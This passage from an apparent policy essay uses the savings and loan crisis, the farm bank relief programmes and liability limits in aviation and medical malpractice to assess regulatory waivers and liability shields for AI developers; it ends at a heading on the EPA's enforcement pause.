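The Board then made such mergers look profitable. Before July 1982, the buyer had to write off the goodwill over ten years, at $2,000 a year. Over roughly the same period, it recorded $2,000 a year of income as it raised the mortgages' book value from $80,000 towards the $100,000 that borrowers would repay, so the two entries cancelled out. From July 1982, the buyer could take up to 40 years to write off the goodwill. Over the full 40 years, the charge was only $500 a year, so the buyer reported an extra $1,500 of profit a year for the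 first decade and then a loss of $500 a year for the next 30 years. Goodwill on thrifts' books grew from $7.9bn in June 1982 to $22bn at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the capital they reported to regulators.

FSLIC also created capital directly. From September 1981, a troubled thrift could sell FSLIC a certificate and count the proceeds as capital, although FSLIC usually paid with a promissory note instead of cash. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 authorised a similar programme of "net worth certificates". A thrift that sold these certificates could pass its capital test without its owners putting any more of their own money at risk.

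Congress and the states meanwhile gave thrifts wider investment powers. A 1980 law let federally chartered thrifts lend more for land purchases and construction, and raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Garn–St Germain removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the property's value, so a thrift could lend a developer the whole appraised value of a project. California went further and let its state-chartered thrifts invest in real estate without limit from January 1983. These were permanent changes in the law, so they count as deregulation rather than forbearance. But they made forbearance more dangerous, because thrifts whose owners had little to lose could now make much riskier loans.

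Construction loans also made it easy to report a profit. A developer who wanted $1m for two years might receive a loan of $1.28m, from which the thrift paid itself $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The thrift could report the fee as income at once, before the developer had repaid anything. According to the FDIC, such loans were most likely the main cause of thrift failures after 1982.

### How the number of insolvent thrifts grew

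Interest rates fell sharply in 1982 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again, but the number of insolvent ones kept rising until it peaked at 705 in 1985. The FDIC figures below use tangible capital.

| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets | FSLIC's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4bn | $6.5bn |
| 1982 | 415 | $220bn | $6.3bn |
| 1984 | 695 | $360bn | $5.6bn |
| 1986 | 672 | $343bn | –$6.3bn |
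| 1988 | 508 | $297bn | –$75.0bn |

The relaxed accounting made it harder for the Board to change course. At the end of 1984, only 71 thrifts were insolvent under the Board's accounting rules, compared with 695 by tangible capital. Enforcement depended on the Board's figures, so supervisors had weak grounds for acting against the other 600 or so. They were also short of staff. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984, and it paid its examiners an average of $24,775 that year, while the Federal Reserve paid $37,900. When the Board moved a district headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, examinations in the district fell by a third.

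The industry's assets grew by 56% in the three years to the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks. Empire Savings and Loan, a thrift in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13m to more than $300m between 1981 and 1983 and failed in March 1984. The Board then restricted the growth of weak thrifts and required others to get approval before growing by more than 25% a year. The industry's growth fell from nearly 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985. The Board therefore had the power to limit growth, and using it when it first granted relief might have prevented many bad loans.

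Careful competitors also suffered, because insolvent thrifts offered high interest rates to attract deposits. By 1987, even sound banks and thrifts in Texas had to pay an estimated half a percentage point more on deposits than institutions elsewhere. Banks also copied some of the thrifts' lending practices, such as asking property developers to put in little of their own money. This is some evidence that relief for one firm makes its rivals less careful, although the FDIC points out that banks were already moving into commercial property for other reasons.

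Congress first provided money in 1987, when it let FSLIC borrow $10.8bn, but no more than $3.75bn in any year. FSLIC dealt with 222 thrifts in 1988, largely by giving buyers notes, guarantees and tax breaks, which ultimately cost more than cash would have. In August 1989 Congress abolished FSLIC and the Board, tightened capital rules, and gave a new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, $50bn to close or sell failed thrifts. Congress later raised the total to $105bn, of which the agency used about $91bn.

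Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the final bill at $152.9bn and counts 1,043 failures from 1986 to 1995. Taxpayers paid $123.8bn and the thrift industry paid the rest. Some published estimates ran as high as $500bn, partly because they included decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut argue that adding interest is double counting, since a house bought for $100,000 still costs $100,000 if the buyer takes out a mortgage.

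These totals include losses that forbearance did not cause. Much of the loss had already happened by 1982, and taxpayers would have had to cover a large part of it even if regulators had acted at once. Curry and Shibut list ten causes of the collapse, including interest rates, deregulation, regional slumps and a 1986 tax change that hurt commercial property, but do not estimate how much of the loss each one caused. To find the cost of forbearance, economists had to estimate what would have happened without it.

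### Comparing prompt closure with delay

DeGennaro and Thomson identified 996 thrifts, out of 4,038, that fell below the capital standard at the end of 1979. They excluded the 44 that closed or merged in 1980 and followed the other 952. They estimated the market value of each thrift's loans and debts at the end of 1979 by comparing the interest it received or paid with market rates at the time. After adding the costs of selling assets and winding up failed thrifts, they estimated that prompt action in 1980 would have cost $8.4bn.

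By July 1992, regulators had closed 361 of these thrifts at an estimated cost of $49.7bn. Money spent later is less of a burden than money spent at once, so DeGennaro and Thomson converted this to its value in mid-1980, which was $20.3bn. Waiting had cost at least $12bn more than acting promptly. Under the assumptions least favourable to prompt action, acting promptly would have cost $14.7bn, still about $5.6bn less than waiting. When they extended the study to August 1994, the number of closed thrifts rose to 372 and the extra cost of delay rose to more than $16bn in 1979 dollars.

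The sample includes thrifts that recovered, 186 of which were still independent in 1992, so the study avoids the common mistake of looking only at failures. Those recoveries did little for taxpayers because the owners kept the gains. DeGennaro and Thomson write that the government "nationalized the downside risk and privatized the upside gains". The estimate leaves out some costs of delay because it treats mergers as free, even those the government arranged with tax breaks.

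But the comparison doesn't separate the harm done by forbearance from other causes. The cost of delay includes losses from everything that happened to these thrifts after 1980, such as deregulation, weak supervision, fraud and the collapse of property prices in Texas. If regulators had waited but kept the old limits on lending, the cost might have been much smaller. The estimate for prompt action also assumes that the government could have sold the mortgages at late-1979 prices. Interest rates then rose further, so if other insured thrifts had bought the mortgages, FSLIC would still have had to cover some of the loss.

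Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office found a larger cost. He estimated that closing 1,130 thrifts cost $66bn more, in 1990 dollars, than it would have if regulators had closed each one when it first became insolvent. His sample contained only failures, so the figure may be too high. In his data, thrifts that regulators closed in 1980 had been insolvent for about five months on average, compared with 42 months for those closed in 1988.

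### How much another year of waiting cost

Kane and Yu studied a later period, from 1985 to 1989, and asked whether waiting still made things worse. Using market values, they counted 1,194 insolvent thrifts at the end of 1986, well above the official figures. An insolvent thrift could stay open only because the government guaranteed its deposits, so they treated the government as an investor that had supplied the missing capital. They estimated FSLIC's stake in insolvent thrifts at $31.8bn at the end of 1985 and $50.7bn at the end of 1988. A private investor would have demanded a high return on such a risky stake, so Kane and Yu applied a rate of 20% a year.

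The table compares the cost of closing every insolvent thrift immediately with the cost of waiting one year and then closing them. It assumes that selling a failed thrift costs 9% of its assets. The last column gives the missing capital in thrifts that became insolvent during the year of waiting.

| Thrifts insolvent at the end of | Close at once | Wait a year | Saved by waiting | Missing capital in newly insolvent thrifts |
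|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $83.7bn | $93.5bn | –$9.8bn | $10.4bn |
| 1986 | $108.3bn | $92.6bn | $15.7bn | $4.2bn |
| 1987 | $88.6bn | $100.7bn | –$12.1bn | $23.5bn |
| 1988 | $96.2bn | $67.2bn | $29.0bn | $18.1bn |

A year's delay saved money in two years and lost money in two others, 1985 and 1987. Those losses remain even without the 20% charge. Even if delay caused every new insolvency in the last column, it still saved about $11bn in each of the two years with savings. Kane and Yu doubt that these were real gains, because delay also paid for buildings that nobody needed. The 1988 saving may also be overstated, because the resolution costs used to calculate it leave out 281 thrifts that the government had taken over.

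These results are a better argument against open-ended forbearance than against a short delay. Regulators rarely closed thrifts after a good year, when closing them would have been cheaper, so the gains from good years did not last. In 1987, for example, 367 thrifts became solvent again by market value and ended the year with a combined $8.3bn of capital, but that capital belonged to their private owners.

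Other economists doubted that forbearance cost much. Lawrence White, a former member of the Board, argued that by 1986 it was too late for FSLIC to reduce its losses much. George Benston and Mike Carhill, using the same reports as Kane and Yu, concluded that forbearance had paid off for taxpayers, partly because many troubled thrifts had not "gambled for resurrection" by taking risky bets because others would bear the losses.

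Fraud attracted more attention from the press, but it accounted for only about 10% of the cost of closing thrifts, according to Thomson. Relaxed ownership rules and fewer examinations also made fraud easier, and the 10% figure does not show how much of the fraud would have happened without them.

### Comparing states that received more and less forbearance

Savings banks received relief on stricter terms. Like savings and loans, they made long mortgages and suffered from the rise in interest rates, but many were insured by the FDIC, which had more money than FSLIC and over 3,500 employees to FSLIC's 34. The FDIC issued net worth certificates more widely than the Board did, but it restricted savings banks' growth and allowed them fewer accounting tricks. Their failures cost far less. This supports the case for conditional relief, though the FDIC's greater resources may have mattered as much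 as its conditions.

Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, used this split to study the wider economy. He measured forbearance in each state by the share of banking assets held by institutions that had too little capital but stayed open. Simply comparing states could mislead, because regulators might have been more lenient where the economy was already weak, so he relied on two differences that local conditions in the 1980s did not cause.

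The first was whether a state had offered savings bank charters since before the crisis, which in most cases depended on how savings banks spread in the 19th century. States with such charters had more institutions under the FDIC and so received less forbearance. The second was how lenient regulators were in the rest of a state's supervisory district, since some district offices closed failed thrifts faster than others.

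States with more forbearance had a property boom and then a larger bust. During the forbearance years, annual house-price growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher in a state at the 75th percentile of forbearance than in one at the 25th. After 1989, growth fell by about 4.5 points more in the higher-forbearance state. Lenders in high-forbearance states put more money into risky property loans even as the share of empty homes and flats rose.

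Hundtofte found no consistent gain in economic output while forbearance lasted, but a typical increase in forbearance (one standard deviation) was followed by a drop of about one percentage point in annual growth. Average growth over the 20 years he studied was 3%. He obtained similar results when he compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders.

This method controls well for interest rates, because every state faced the same ones. It also provides evidence against fraud as the main explanation, since states with more forbearance did not have clearly higher costs from criminal cases. It is less able to separate the effects of forbearance from those of supervision, because an office that was slow to close thrifts may also have been slow to examine them. State deregulation also complicates the comparison, because Texas, Florida and California gave their thrifts unusually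 wide powers, and comparing states within the same region removes only some of that difference.

Together, the studies provide strong evidence that long forbearance with few conditions was expensive. The evidence that a brief delay would have done much harm is weaker, particularly if regulators had restricted thrifts' lending and growth in the meantime.

### Fixed triggers after 1991

Congress responded in 1991 by limiting regulators' freedom to wait. The FDIC Improvement Act introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to take specified steps as an institution's capital falls. DeGennaro and Thomson put the main thresholds at 4% and 2% of assets. Most institutions with less than 4% counted as undercapitalised. An undercapitalised institution must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its capital falls below 2%, regulators must normally take control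 of it within 90 days. Of the 186 independent thrifts left in the 1992 study, 60 were below 4%, including 17 below 2%.

The aim was to force the owners of an insolvent institution, as a private insurer would, to find new money quickly or lose the business. Owners who expect this have a reason to be careful while they still have capital to lose. Officials also find it harder to postpone bad news until someone else is in charge.

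The SANDBOX Act has no comparable trigger, since even an uncorrected breach need not end a waiver. A bill could instead require suspension after a certain number or type of incidents. The thrift record suggests that such a trigger works only if the measurement behind it is accurate. Under the Board's accounting in 1984, a rule to close insolvent thrifts would have missed about nine in ten of them.

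### The Winstar lawsuits

Withdrawing relief also caused harm. The 1989 law phased out supervisory goodwill over five years, although the Board had told some buyers that they could count it as capital for much longer. Many thrifts suddenly had too little capital. Some shrank or raised new money, and regulators closed others.

Three of the buyers sued for breach of contract, and on July 1, 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *United States v. Winstar*. Seven justices rejected the government's defences, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. Congress could change the capital rules, but the government had to compensate firms it had promised the old treatment.

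Working out the compensation took years. Curry and Shibut report that by July 2000, 141 buyers had sued, and court awards and settlements had reached about $1.2bn. Most of that was one award of $909m to Glendale Federal, a California thrift that had taken over a failing one in Florida in return for a promise that its goodwill would count for 40 years. An appeals court set the award aside in 2001. Citron (2001), who had worked on the government's side of the case, argues in *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* that Glendale did the government no favour, because Glendale was losing money itself when it made the deal. Lawyers for the thrifts had predicted a total bill of $30bn to $50bn. About 33 of the cases were still pending in 2006, according to a Department of Justice brief.

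The threat of losing an AI waiver deters carelessness only if the government can afford to withdraw the waiver. A developer with a waiver agreement under the SANDBOX Act might bring a claim like those in these cases if Congress restored the waived rule early. The agreement could prevent this by stating that the developer bears the risk of a change in the law.

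## Whether weak institutions gamble, and whether AI developers resemble them

The cost of forbearance toward thrifts depended largely on what they did with the extra time. The owners of an insolvent firm have already lost their investment, so a risky bet can only help them. Economists call taking such bets gambling for resurrection. If forbearance by itself makes weak firms gamble, the thrift record is a strong warning against forbearance for AI developers. If it does so only under certain conditions, the warning applies to developers only to the extent that they meet those conditions.

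Suppose a thrift has assets of 100 and owes 105 to insured depositors. If regulators closed it now, the owners would get nothing and the deposit insurer would lose 5. Instead they let it stay open, and it makes a loan with even odds of gaining 20 or losing 30, which loses 5 on average. If the loan pays off, the thrift has 120, repays its depositors and has 15 left for the owners. If the loan fails, the thrift has 70 and the insurer loses 35. The loan therefore gives the owners an expected gain of 7.5 and raises the insurer's expected loss from 5 to 17.5.

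Owners with more to lose would refuse. If the thrift had assets of 135, their stake would be 30, and the same bet would leave them with either 50 or nothing, an average of 25. The bet breaks even at a stake of 20. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* (2024) points out that franchise value, the income a bank's owners can expect if it stays in business, may also restrain risk-taking. Owners with capital of 10 and a franchise worth 15 would have a total stake of 25 and would turn this bet down.

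### Gambling and looting

*Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) argues that gambling cannot explain how the worst thrifts behaved. A gambler wants the bet to pay off, so he has some reason to choose borrowers who might repay. Many thrifts kept poor records of their loans, did not check what applicants told them, and sometimes lent without asking for an application. Akerlof and Romer conclude that the owners of such thrifts were aiming to bankrupt them at a profit.

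In their model, an owner compares a thrift's true worth with the most the rules let the owner take out of it. Suppose the thrift is worth 10 and the owner can take out 15. The owner takes the 15 and lets the thrift default. If the accounts must show a profit before the owner can take the money, the owner may also make loans that bring in large fees now and lose 40 later. The owner ends up 5 better off than by running the thrift honestly, and the insurer loses 45. This can happen even if the thrift is solvent at the start and nobody gambles.

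Owners could also extract money through deals between companies they controlled. In 1988 Southmark Corporation gave San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a Houston thrift it owned, a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6m, and regulators approved the exchange. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

Looting was easiest where one person or company controlled a thrift. Regulators had prevented such control until the 1980s. Managers of thrifts with many shareholders had jobs and reputations to protect. How common looting was is unclear. The FDIC cites research in which fraud and insider abuse contributed to somewhere between 25% and 75% of thrift failures from 1980 to 1988.

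The distinction between gambling and looting affects which safeguards work. Requiring owners to keep more of their own money in a thrift discourages gambling. Preventing looting also requires accurate accounts and limits on what owners can withdraw, because owners can otherwise take out cash against capital that exists only on paper.

### How weak thrifts and banks behaved

*Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions* (DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson, 1991) followed the 300 largest thrifts whose capital was below 5% of assets at the end of 1979. Ten years later, only 13% had survived and rebuilt their capital to that level. Regulators had closed 25%, 30% had merged, and 32% were still open but short of capital. The table compares the thrifts that recovered with all the others.

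| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth, end of 1979 to mid-1985 | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| Average yearly growth, mid-1985 to end of 1989 | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Retail deposits as a share of assets, mid-1985 | 75% | 54% |

Even the thrifts that recovered grew very quickly until 1985, but they funded most of their growth with ordinary customers' deposits. The others relied more on large deposits that moved wherever interest rates were highest. They also held more land loans, commercial property loans and junk bonds, without earning significantly more income from their riskier investments.

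This pattern fits gambling but does not prove it, because managers who sincerely misjudged the property market would have left similar accounts. The study found little sign of looting. Thrifts that failed to recover did not spend more on directors' fees, offices or travel, though those figures would not reveal deals like Southmark's.

DeGennaro and colleagues also found that the accounts for 1979 did not show which thrifts would recover. A regulator could therefore have learned little from the financial data about which weak thrifts deserved more time, which makes conditions imposed after the relief begins more important.

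Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, examined thrifts in the Southeast because they thought the effect of leaving insolvent thrifts open had "not been well established". They estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts to test whether later losses depended on how weak the thrift already was or on something else, such as deregulation or too much lending in one region. The distinction matters because a thrift that lent only in Houston would have lost money when oil prices collapsed, even if its owners had never gambled.

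The most direct challenge to the theory comes from research on banks. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) studies 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, each of which included a financial crisis. It counts a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth both for capital relative to assets and for a standard measure of its distance from default. If such banks gamble, they should borrow more and take more risk.

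On average, distressed banks reduced their risk. In the year after a bank became distressed, its ratio of capital to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis, and by less during a crisis. Distressed banks closed branches, cut staff and dividends, and raised new capital. Their earnings became steadier, and they lent less to their own executives. Banks that later failed also cut their assets and staff, but their losses exceeded the savings.

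An earlier version of the paper, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), found that banks cut back to a similar extent in both periods even though the rules had changed greatly. It concluded that economic pressures beyond formal regulation encouraged managers to be careful. The result is surprising because many banking economists had assumed that distressed banks gamble. In a presentation of their work, Ben-David and colleagues quoted a 2004 paper that called gambling one of the "typical behaviors for banks experiencing financial distress".

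Even if distressed banks are cautious on average, a few large gamblers could cost an insurer more than many cautious banks save it. Ben-David and colleagues accept that some distressed banks may have gambled, and that banks might have cut their risks further without a government safety net.

Differences in regulation probably explain much of the contrast with thrifts. The FDIC says moral hazard mattered more among thrifts mainly because their regulators let so many operate for long periods with little or no capital. Many insolvent thrifts stayed open for years, while bank regulators usually acted sooner. The FDIC identified 343 failed banks that stayed open longer than the 1991 rules on prompt corrective action would have allowed, typically by about six months. It estimated the avoidable cost at $825m, or 8% of the cost of resolving those banks.

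### Relief for farm banks after 1986

Relief for farm banks is the usual example of forbearance that worked. Farmland in Iowa lost about half its value after 1981, and many farmers could not repay their loans. Banks that specialised in farm lending made up more than half of all American bank failures in 1985. In March 1986, under pressure from Congress, bank regulators announced a relief programme for farm banks and banks that lent to oil and gas companies.

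The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* sets out the terms. Regulators normally required capital of about 6% of assets, but would take no action against a participating bank that had at least 4%. The bank had to show that its weakness came from economic conditions rather than mismanagement. It had to submit a plan to restore its capital within seven years and report on progress every year. The regulators called proposals to let banks postpone recording their losses "accounting gimmicks" and rejected them.

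The programme had admitted only 52 banks by the end of 1986, and some legislators complained that the conditions were too strict. In mid-1987 the regulators dropped the 4% minimum and opened the programme to any bank whose difficulties were mainly beyond its managers' control. They admitted 156 banks that year and 93 in the next two years.

Congress still thought the relief inadequate and created a smaller programme in 1987, which let farm banks spread their loan losses over several years. The table compares the two farm programmes with the net worth certificates for savings banks described earlier. For the farm programmes, it counts banks as survivors if they were independent a year after leaving the programme or had merged without the FDIC's help.

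| Programme | Banks | Survived | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks, from 1982 | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| Farm, energy and later other banks, from 1986 | 301 | 236 | 65 |
| Farm banks only, from 1987 | 33 | 29 | 4 |

Most of the banks that failed in the 1986 programme had assets below $100m. Losses at these smaller banks averaged 21% of assets, compared with 22% at failed banks of similar size outside the programme. The extra time therefore does not seem to have increased losses much. But this does not show that waiting cost less than prompt closure, because regulators may have closed the other banks late too.

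The high survival rate is partly due to timing. The share of farm banks' loans that were in serious trouble peaked at 6.7% in mid-1986, just after the programme began, and fell to 2.6% by the end of 1990 as farming recovered. Many participants were also much stronger than the insolvent thrifts. The FDIC estimates that the 1991 rules might have closed only 50 of the 236 survivors, which suggests that most still had some capital to lose. Edward Kane, the economist who criticised thrift forbearance, objected to counting survivors at all. The government had in effect given these banks capital without asking for dividends, and Kane wanted to know whether society got an adequate return on it.

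The requirement to exclude mismanaged banks was hard to apply. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* reports that most failed farm banks were in counties where other farm banks stayed profitable. Of the farm banks operating in 1982, the fifth with the highest loan-to-asset ratios failed at a rate of 10.3% in 1986 and 1987, more than six times the rate among the rest. The farm slump hurt all of these banks, but their managers' earlier choices strongly affected which ones survived.

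### When relief leads to gambling

Four conditions help explain why thrifts behaved so much worse than these banks.

| Condition | Insolvent thrifts in the early 1980s | Banks in the 1986 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Owners have little to lose | Many had no tangible capital | Capital of at least 4% of assets until mid-1987 |
| Funding does not react to risk | Insured deposits, with the same premium for every thrift | Insured deposits, with the same premium for every bank |
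| The firm is free to grow | Regulators encouraged growth until 1985 | Regulators tried to restrain risk-taking |
| Supervision is weak | Too few examiners for hundreds of weak thrifts | Annual reports and close monitoring |

Insured funding cannot be the whole explanation, because both groups had it. The FDIC adds that bank failures were rare for decades before the 1980s, even though flat-rate insurance already existed. Insurance made gambling possible, but owners also needed a reason to gamble and the freedom to do it.

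The comparison cannot show how much each condition mattered, because thrifts met all four at once. Banks may have done better mainly because their problems were temporary, but the FDIC thinks the most important difference was that bank regulators tried to control risk-taking while thrift regulators encouraged it.

### How AI developers compare

The largest AI developers have much more of their owners' money at stake than insolvent thrifts did. Google and Meta could lose profits from advertising and other established businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised large sums from investors, whose shares would lose value after a serious accident. A regulatory waiver does not remove that stake, whereas capital forbearance let thrifts keep operating after their owners' stake was gone.

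A start-up with only a few months of cash is closer to an insolvent thrift. If its investors will provide more money only after an impressive trial, a cautious delay could end the company just as an accident could. Its owners may then prefer a hasty trial with a small chance of success. Officials who grant relief could ask how long an applicant can keep operating without new funds, much as bank regulators asked about capital.

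No government insurer promises to repay AI developers' investors, who can refuse to provide more money if they think managers are reckless. But investors have little reason to worry about harm that the company would never have to pay for. The victims would bear those losses much as the deposit insurer did, but unlike the insurer, they would not have been paid a premium.

Expectations of a rescue could weaken this discipline further. When regulators saved Continental Illinois in 1984, they promised to protect even its uninsured depositors. Such rescues encouraged a belief that all deposits at large banks were safe, and the FDIC says this belief severely limited depositors' influence over those banks. Investors who expected the government to rescue a leading AI developer would similarly have less reason to ask about its safeguards.

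AI developers most resemble thrifts in their freedom to grow. A thrift still had to attract deposits and find borrowers before it could expand, but a developer can offer the same software to millions of people soon after testing it on a few hundred. The two American bills would do little to prevent such rapid expansion, because neither limits the size of a trial.

A limit on the number of users during a trial would resemble the growth restrictions that thrift regulators introduced in 1985. Those rules required more capital from thrifts that grew by more than 15% a year, according to Benston and colleagues. An AI regulator could let a trial expand only after the developer had either shown that its safeguards worked at the smaller size or set aside more money for possible damages.

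A pilot in which doctors review an AI system's first prescriptions is easier to supervise than a trial of a general-purpose agent. The thrift record suggests that a regulator should admit no more firms than its staff can inspect. The 301 banks in the 1986 programme had only $13bn of assets between them, and experienced examiners already knew how to assess their loans. Regulators have no equally established way to judge whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate.

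### Where the comparison breaks down

The leading AI developers may have more in common with the growing, profitable banks of the early 1980s than with insolvent thrifts. Examiners told the FDIC that they had struggled to restrain such banks. As long as a bank made money, they found it hard to persuade its managers, or even their own superiors, that trouble lay ahead. Regulators were better at changing the behaviour of banks that had already got into difficulty.

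New banks often did badly even though they began with plenty of capital. By the end of 1994, 16.2% of the banks founded between 1980 and 1990 had failed, compared with 7.6% of those that existed before 1980. Texas strongly influenced these figures, but the pattern held in most areas. According to the FDIC, new banks had strong incentives to lend quickly to use their capital and satisfy shareholders. They did so in crowded markets where they had little experience.

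Relief could therefore be risky even when the developer has plenty of money. Waiting for losses before intervening would repeat a mistake that bank regulators made, because a bank's capital usually fell only after it had made its bad loans. Rapid lending was an earlier but less reliable warning, since many banks that lent heavily survived. An AI regulator faces a similar choice between acting on worrying test results, which may be false alarms, and waiting for an incident.

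Competition can also make a solvent developer gamble. Suppose a developer that has fallen behind will be worth $2bn if it finishes its safety tests. If it skips them, it has a 50% chance of catching up and being worth $15bn, and a 50% chance of causing an accident that ruins the company and does $30bn of harm to others. Skipping the tests is worth $7.5bn on average to the owners, so they prefer it, although it imposes an expected loss of $15bn on everyone else.

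A developer already worth $15bn would have less reason to take such a risk. If skipping the tests gave it an even chance of being worth $20bn or nothing, its owners would lose $5bn on average. But if its managers believe that a rival will overtake it while it runs the tests and reduce its value to $2bn, skipping them looks attractive too. A close race can therefore give a successful company much the same incentive to gamble as an insolvent thrift.

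A fine would not deter either developer, but an enforced rule that they finish the tests before release would. The same was true of the start-up that could not pay for the harm it caused. Waiving such a rule is more dangerous when developers are racing, even if they are all solvent and victims can still sue.

Deposit insurance also limited who suffered when thrifts failed, and the government's losses on insured deposits could not exceed the amount it had guaranteed. No such fund covers AI developers, so victims would bear any harm a developer could not pay for, and that harm has no comparable upper limit.

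## Evidence from aviation, medicine, pollution control and virus tests

Governments have also released solvent firms from lawsuits, penalties or product reviews. This relief is more like what they now offer AI developers than the decision to keep insolvent thrifts open. Researchers or officials measured what happened next in four such cases. Accidents fell after Congress limited lawsuits over old planes, but other kinds of relief seem to have led to more hospital injuries, dirtier air and many unreliable virus tests on the market.

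### Lawsuits over old planes

Small planes last for decades, and people could once sue an American manufacturer over any plane it had ever built. The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars almost anyone hurt on board from suing the manufacturer once the plane is 18 years old. The limit covers planes with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. A replacement part has its own 18-year period. People hurt on the ground can still sue, and a manufacturer can lose its protection if it knowingly hid required safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration.

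The Act gave owners and pilots a reason to take more care. Suppose a crash costs a pilot $500,000, and the pilot expects to recover 60% of that from the manufacturer. A $300 inspection that cuts the chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points saves the pilot only $200 on average, so it isn't worth buying. Without the right to sue, the same inspection saves $500 on average, which is more than it costs.

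A manufacturer that no longer expects to pay for crashes has less reason to build safe planes, so the overall effect of such a law is usually hard to predict. But these planes were at least 18 years old, and their makers could do little to change them. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, therefore used the Act to study how owners and pilots alone responded. They estimated that the Act reduced a plane's chance of an accident by 13.6% (Tabarrok, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Marginal Revolution, 2013).

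Helland and Tabarrok's working version (2008) estimated the reduction at about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. They used a sample of 20,000 planes, covering 1982 to 2003, to compare planes over and under 18 years old before and after the Act. They again found a fall of 11% to 12% when they looked only at planes that reached 18 after 1994. The effect disappeared when they tested a false passage date of 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but that result could be due to chance.

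Owners also retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew them much less at night. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that the FAA blamed on the weather alone, because careful and careless pilots were about equally likely to have them. After the Act, crews of older planes in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

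Some of the improvement reflects less flying, since the study measured accidents per plane rather than per hour flown. It is also unclear whether serious accidents became rarer. In the working version, the whole reduction came from minor accidents, which made up only 12% of the total and would have had to disappear almost completely to account for it. Helland and Tabarrok thought that implausible and gave the breakdown little weight. Their estimate that the Act would prevent 58 deaths a year assumed that fatal accidents fell in proportion to the rest. In the published version, according to Marginal Revolution, both minor and major accidents not involving mechanical failure declined.

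The result provides little evidence about how a developer would behave during an AI test, because the developer can still change its safeguards. It provides more evidence about how the developer's customers would behave. A hospital that could not sue its AI supplier might check the system's output more carefully, which is roughly the reasoning behind the RISE Act. But the RISE Act would protect developers from the day they release a product, whereas an aircraft manufacturer still faces 18 years of possible lawsuits over each new plane.

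Supporters of relief can draw a different lesson from the same industry. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a sharp recovery in manufacturing after the Act. Liability can therefore reduce safety by keeping new products off the market, although AI has not suffered a comparable collapse.

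### Caps on malpractice damages

Hospital patients can do far less than pilots to prevent an accident. Many American states nevertheless cap the damages that an injured patient can win for pain and suffering, but not for medical bills and lost wages. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that hospitals had higher rates of preventable harm after states adopted such caps.

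The study compared five states that introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with control states, according to an abstract of an earlier version that Public Citizen published. It measured safety with the Patient Safety Indicators, federal measures that count events such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient. Relias Media, which publishes for hospital managers, reports that injuries rose but deaths did not. It attributes the rise to clinicians who "relax" when they know the consequences are limited. That explanation is a guess, because the indicators count injuries and don't measure effort. Hospitals might instead have spent less on staff or safety checks.

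States often adopt caps when insurance premiums are rising or doctors are threatening to leave, either of which could itself affect care. The indicators also come from hospitals' own records. If a cap made hospitals less afraid of lawsuits, staff might have recorded complications more openly, and measured harm would have risen even if patients were no less safe. Deaths, which are harder to leave out of the records, did not rise. That is consistent with more open recording, but also with a real increase in less serious injuries.

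In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena reached a more sceptical conclusion. They used national hospital data from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, and also relied on legal changes such as damage caps. They estimated that the liability system plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. Their measures were broader, and included cancer screening and avoidable hospital stays. Few patients sue over a missed screening, so a cap would probably affect screening less than it affects surgical errors.

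Reformers have another explanation for small effects. They often argue that most claims have nothing to do with how well the doctor performed, according to *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk* (Black, Wagner and Zabinski, 2017). If that were true, being careful would do little to protect doctors from lawsuits, and a cap would remove little deterrence. A review on the law site Jotwell calls the wider evidence on whether lawsuits deter carelessness "maddeningly inconclusive".

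The size of the cap on damages may matter too. In the running example, with the fine in force, the developer spends $3m on safeguards when damages are $80m. It would still spend $3m if a cap cut damages to $65m, but only $1m if a cap cut them to $40m. Studies that combine mild and severe caps could therefore find a small average effect even if the severe caps substantially reduced spending on safeguards.

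This case is closer to AI testing than the aviation case is, because hospitals were still making decisions about safety when their liability fell, and patients had to trust them. But the caps were permanent and removed only part of the damages. Doctors also answer to licensing boards, while AI developers do not. A full liability shield during an AI trial would therefore remove more of the deterrent, with less other oversight to make up for it.

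### The EPA's pause in enforcement

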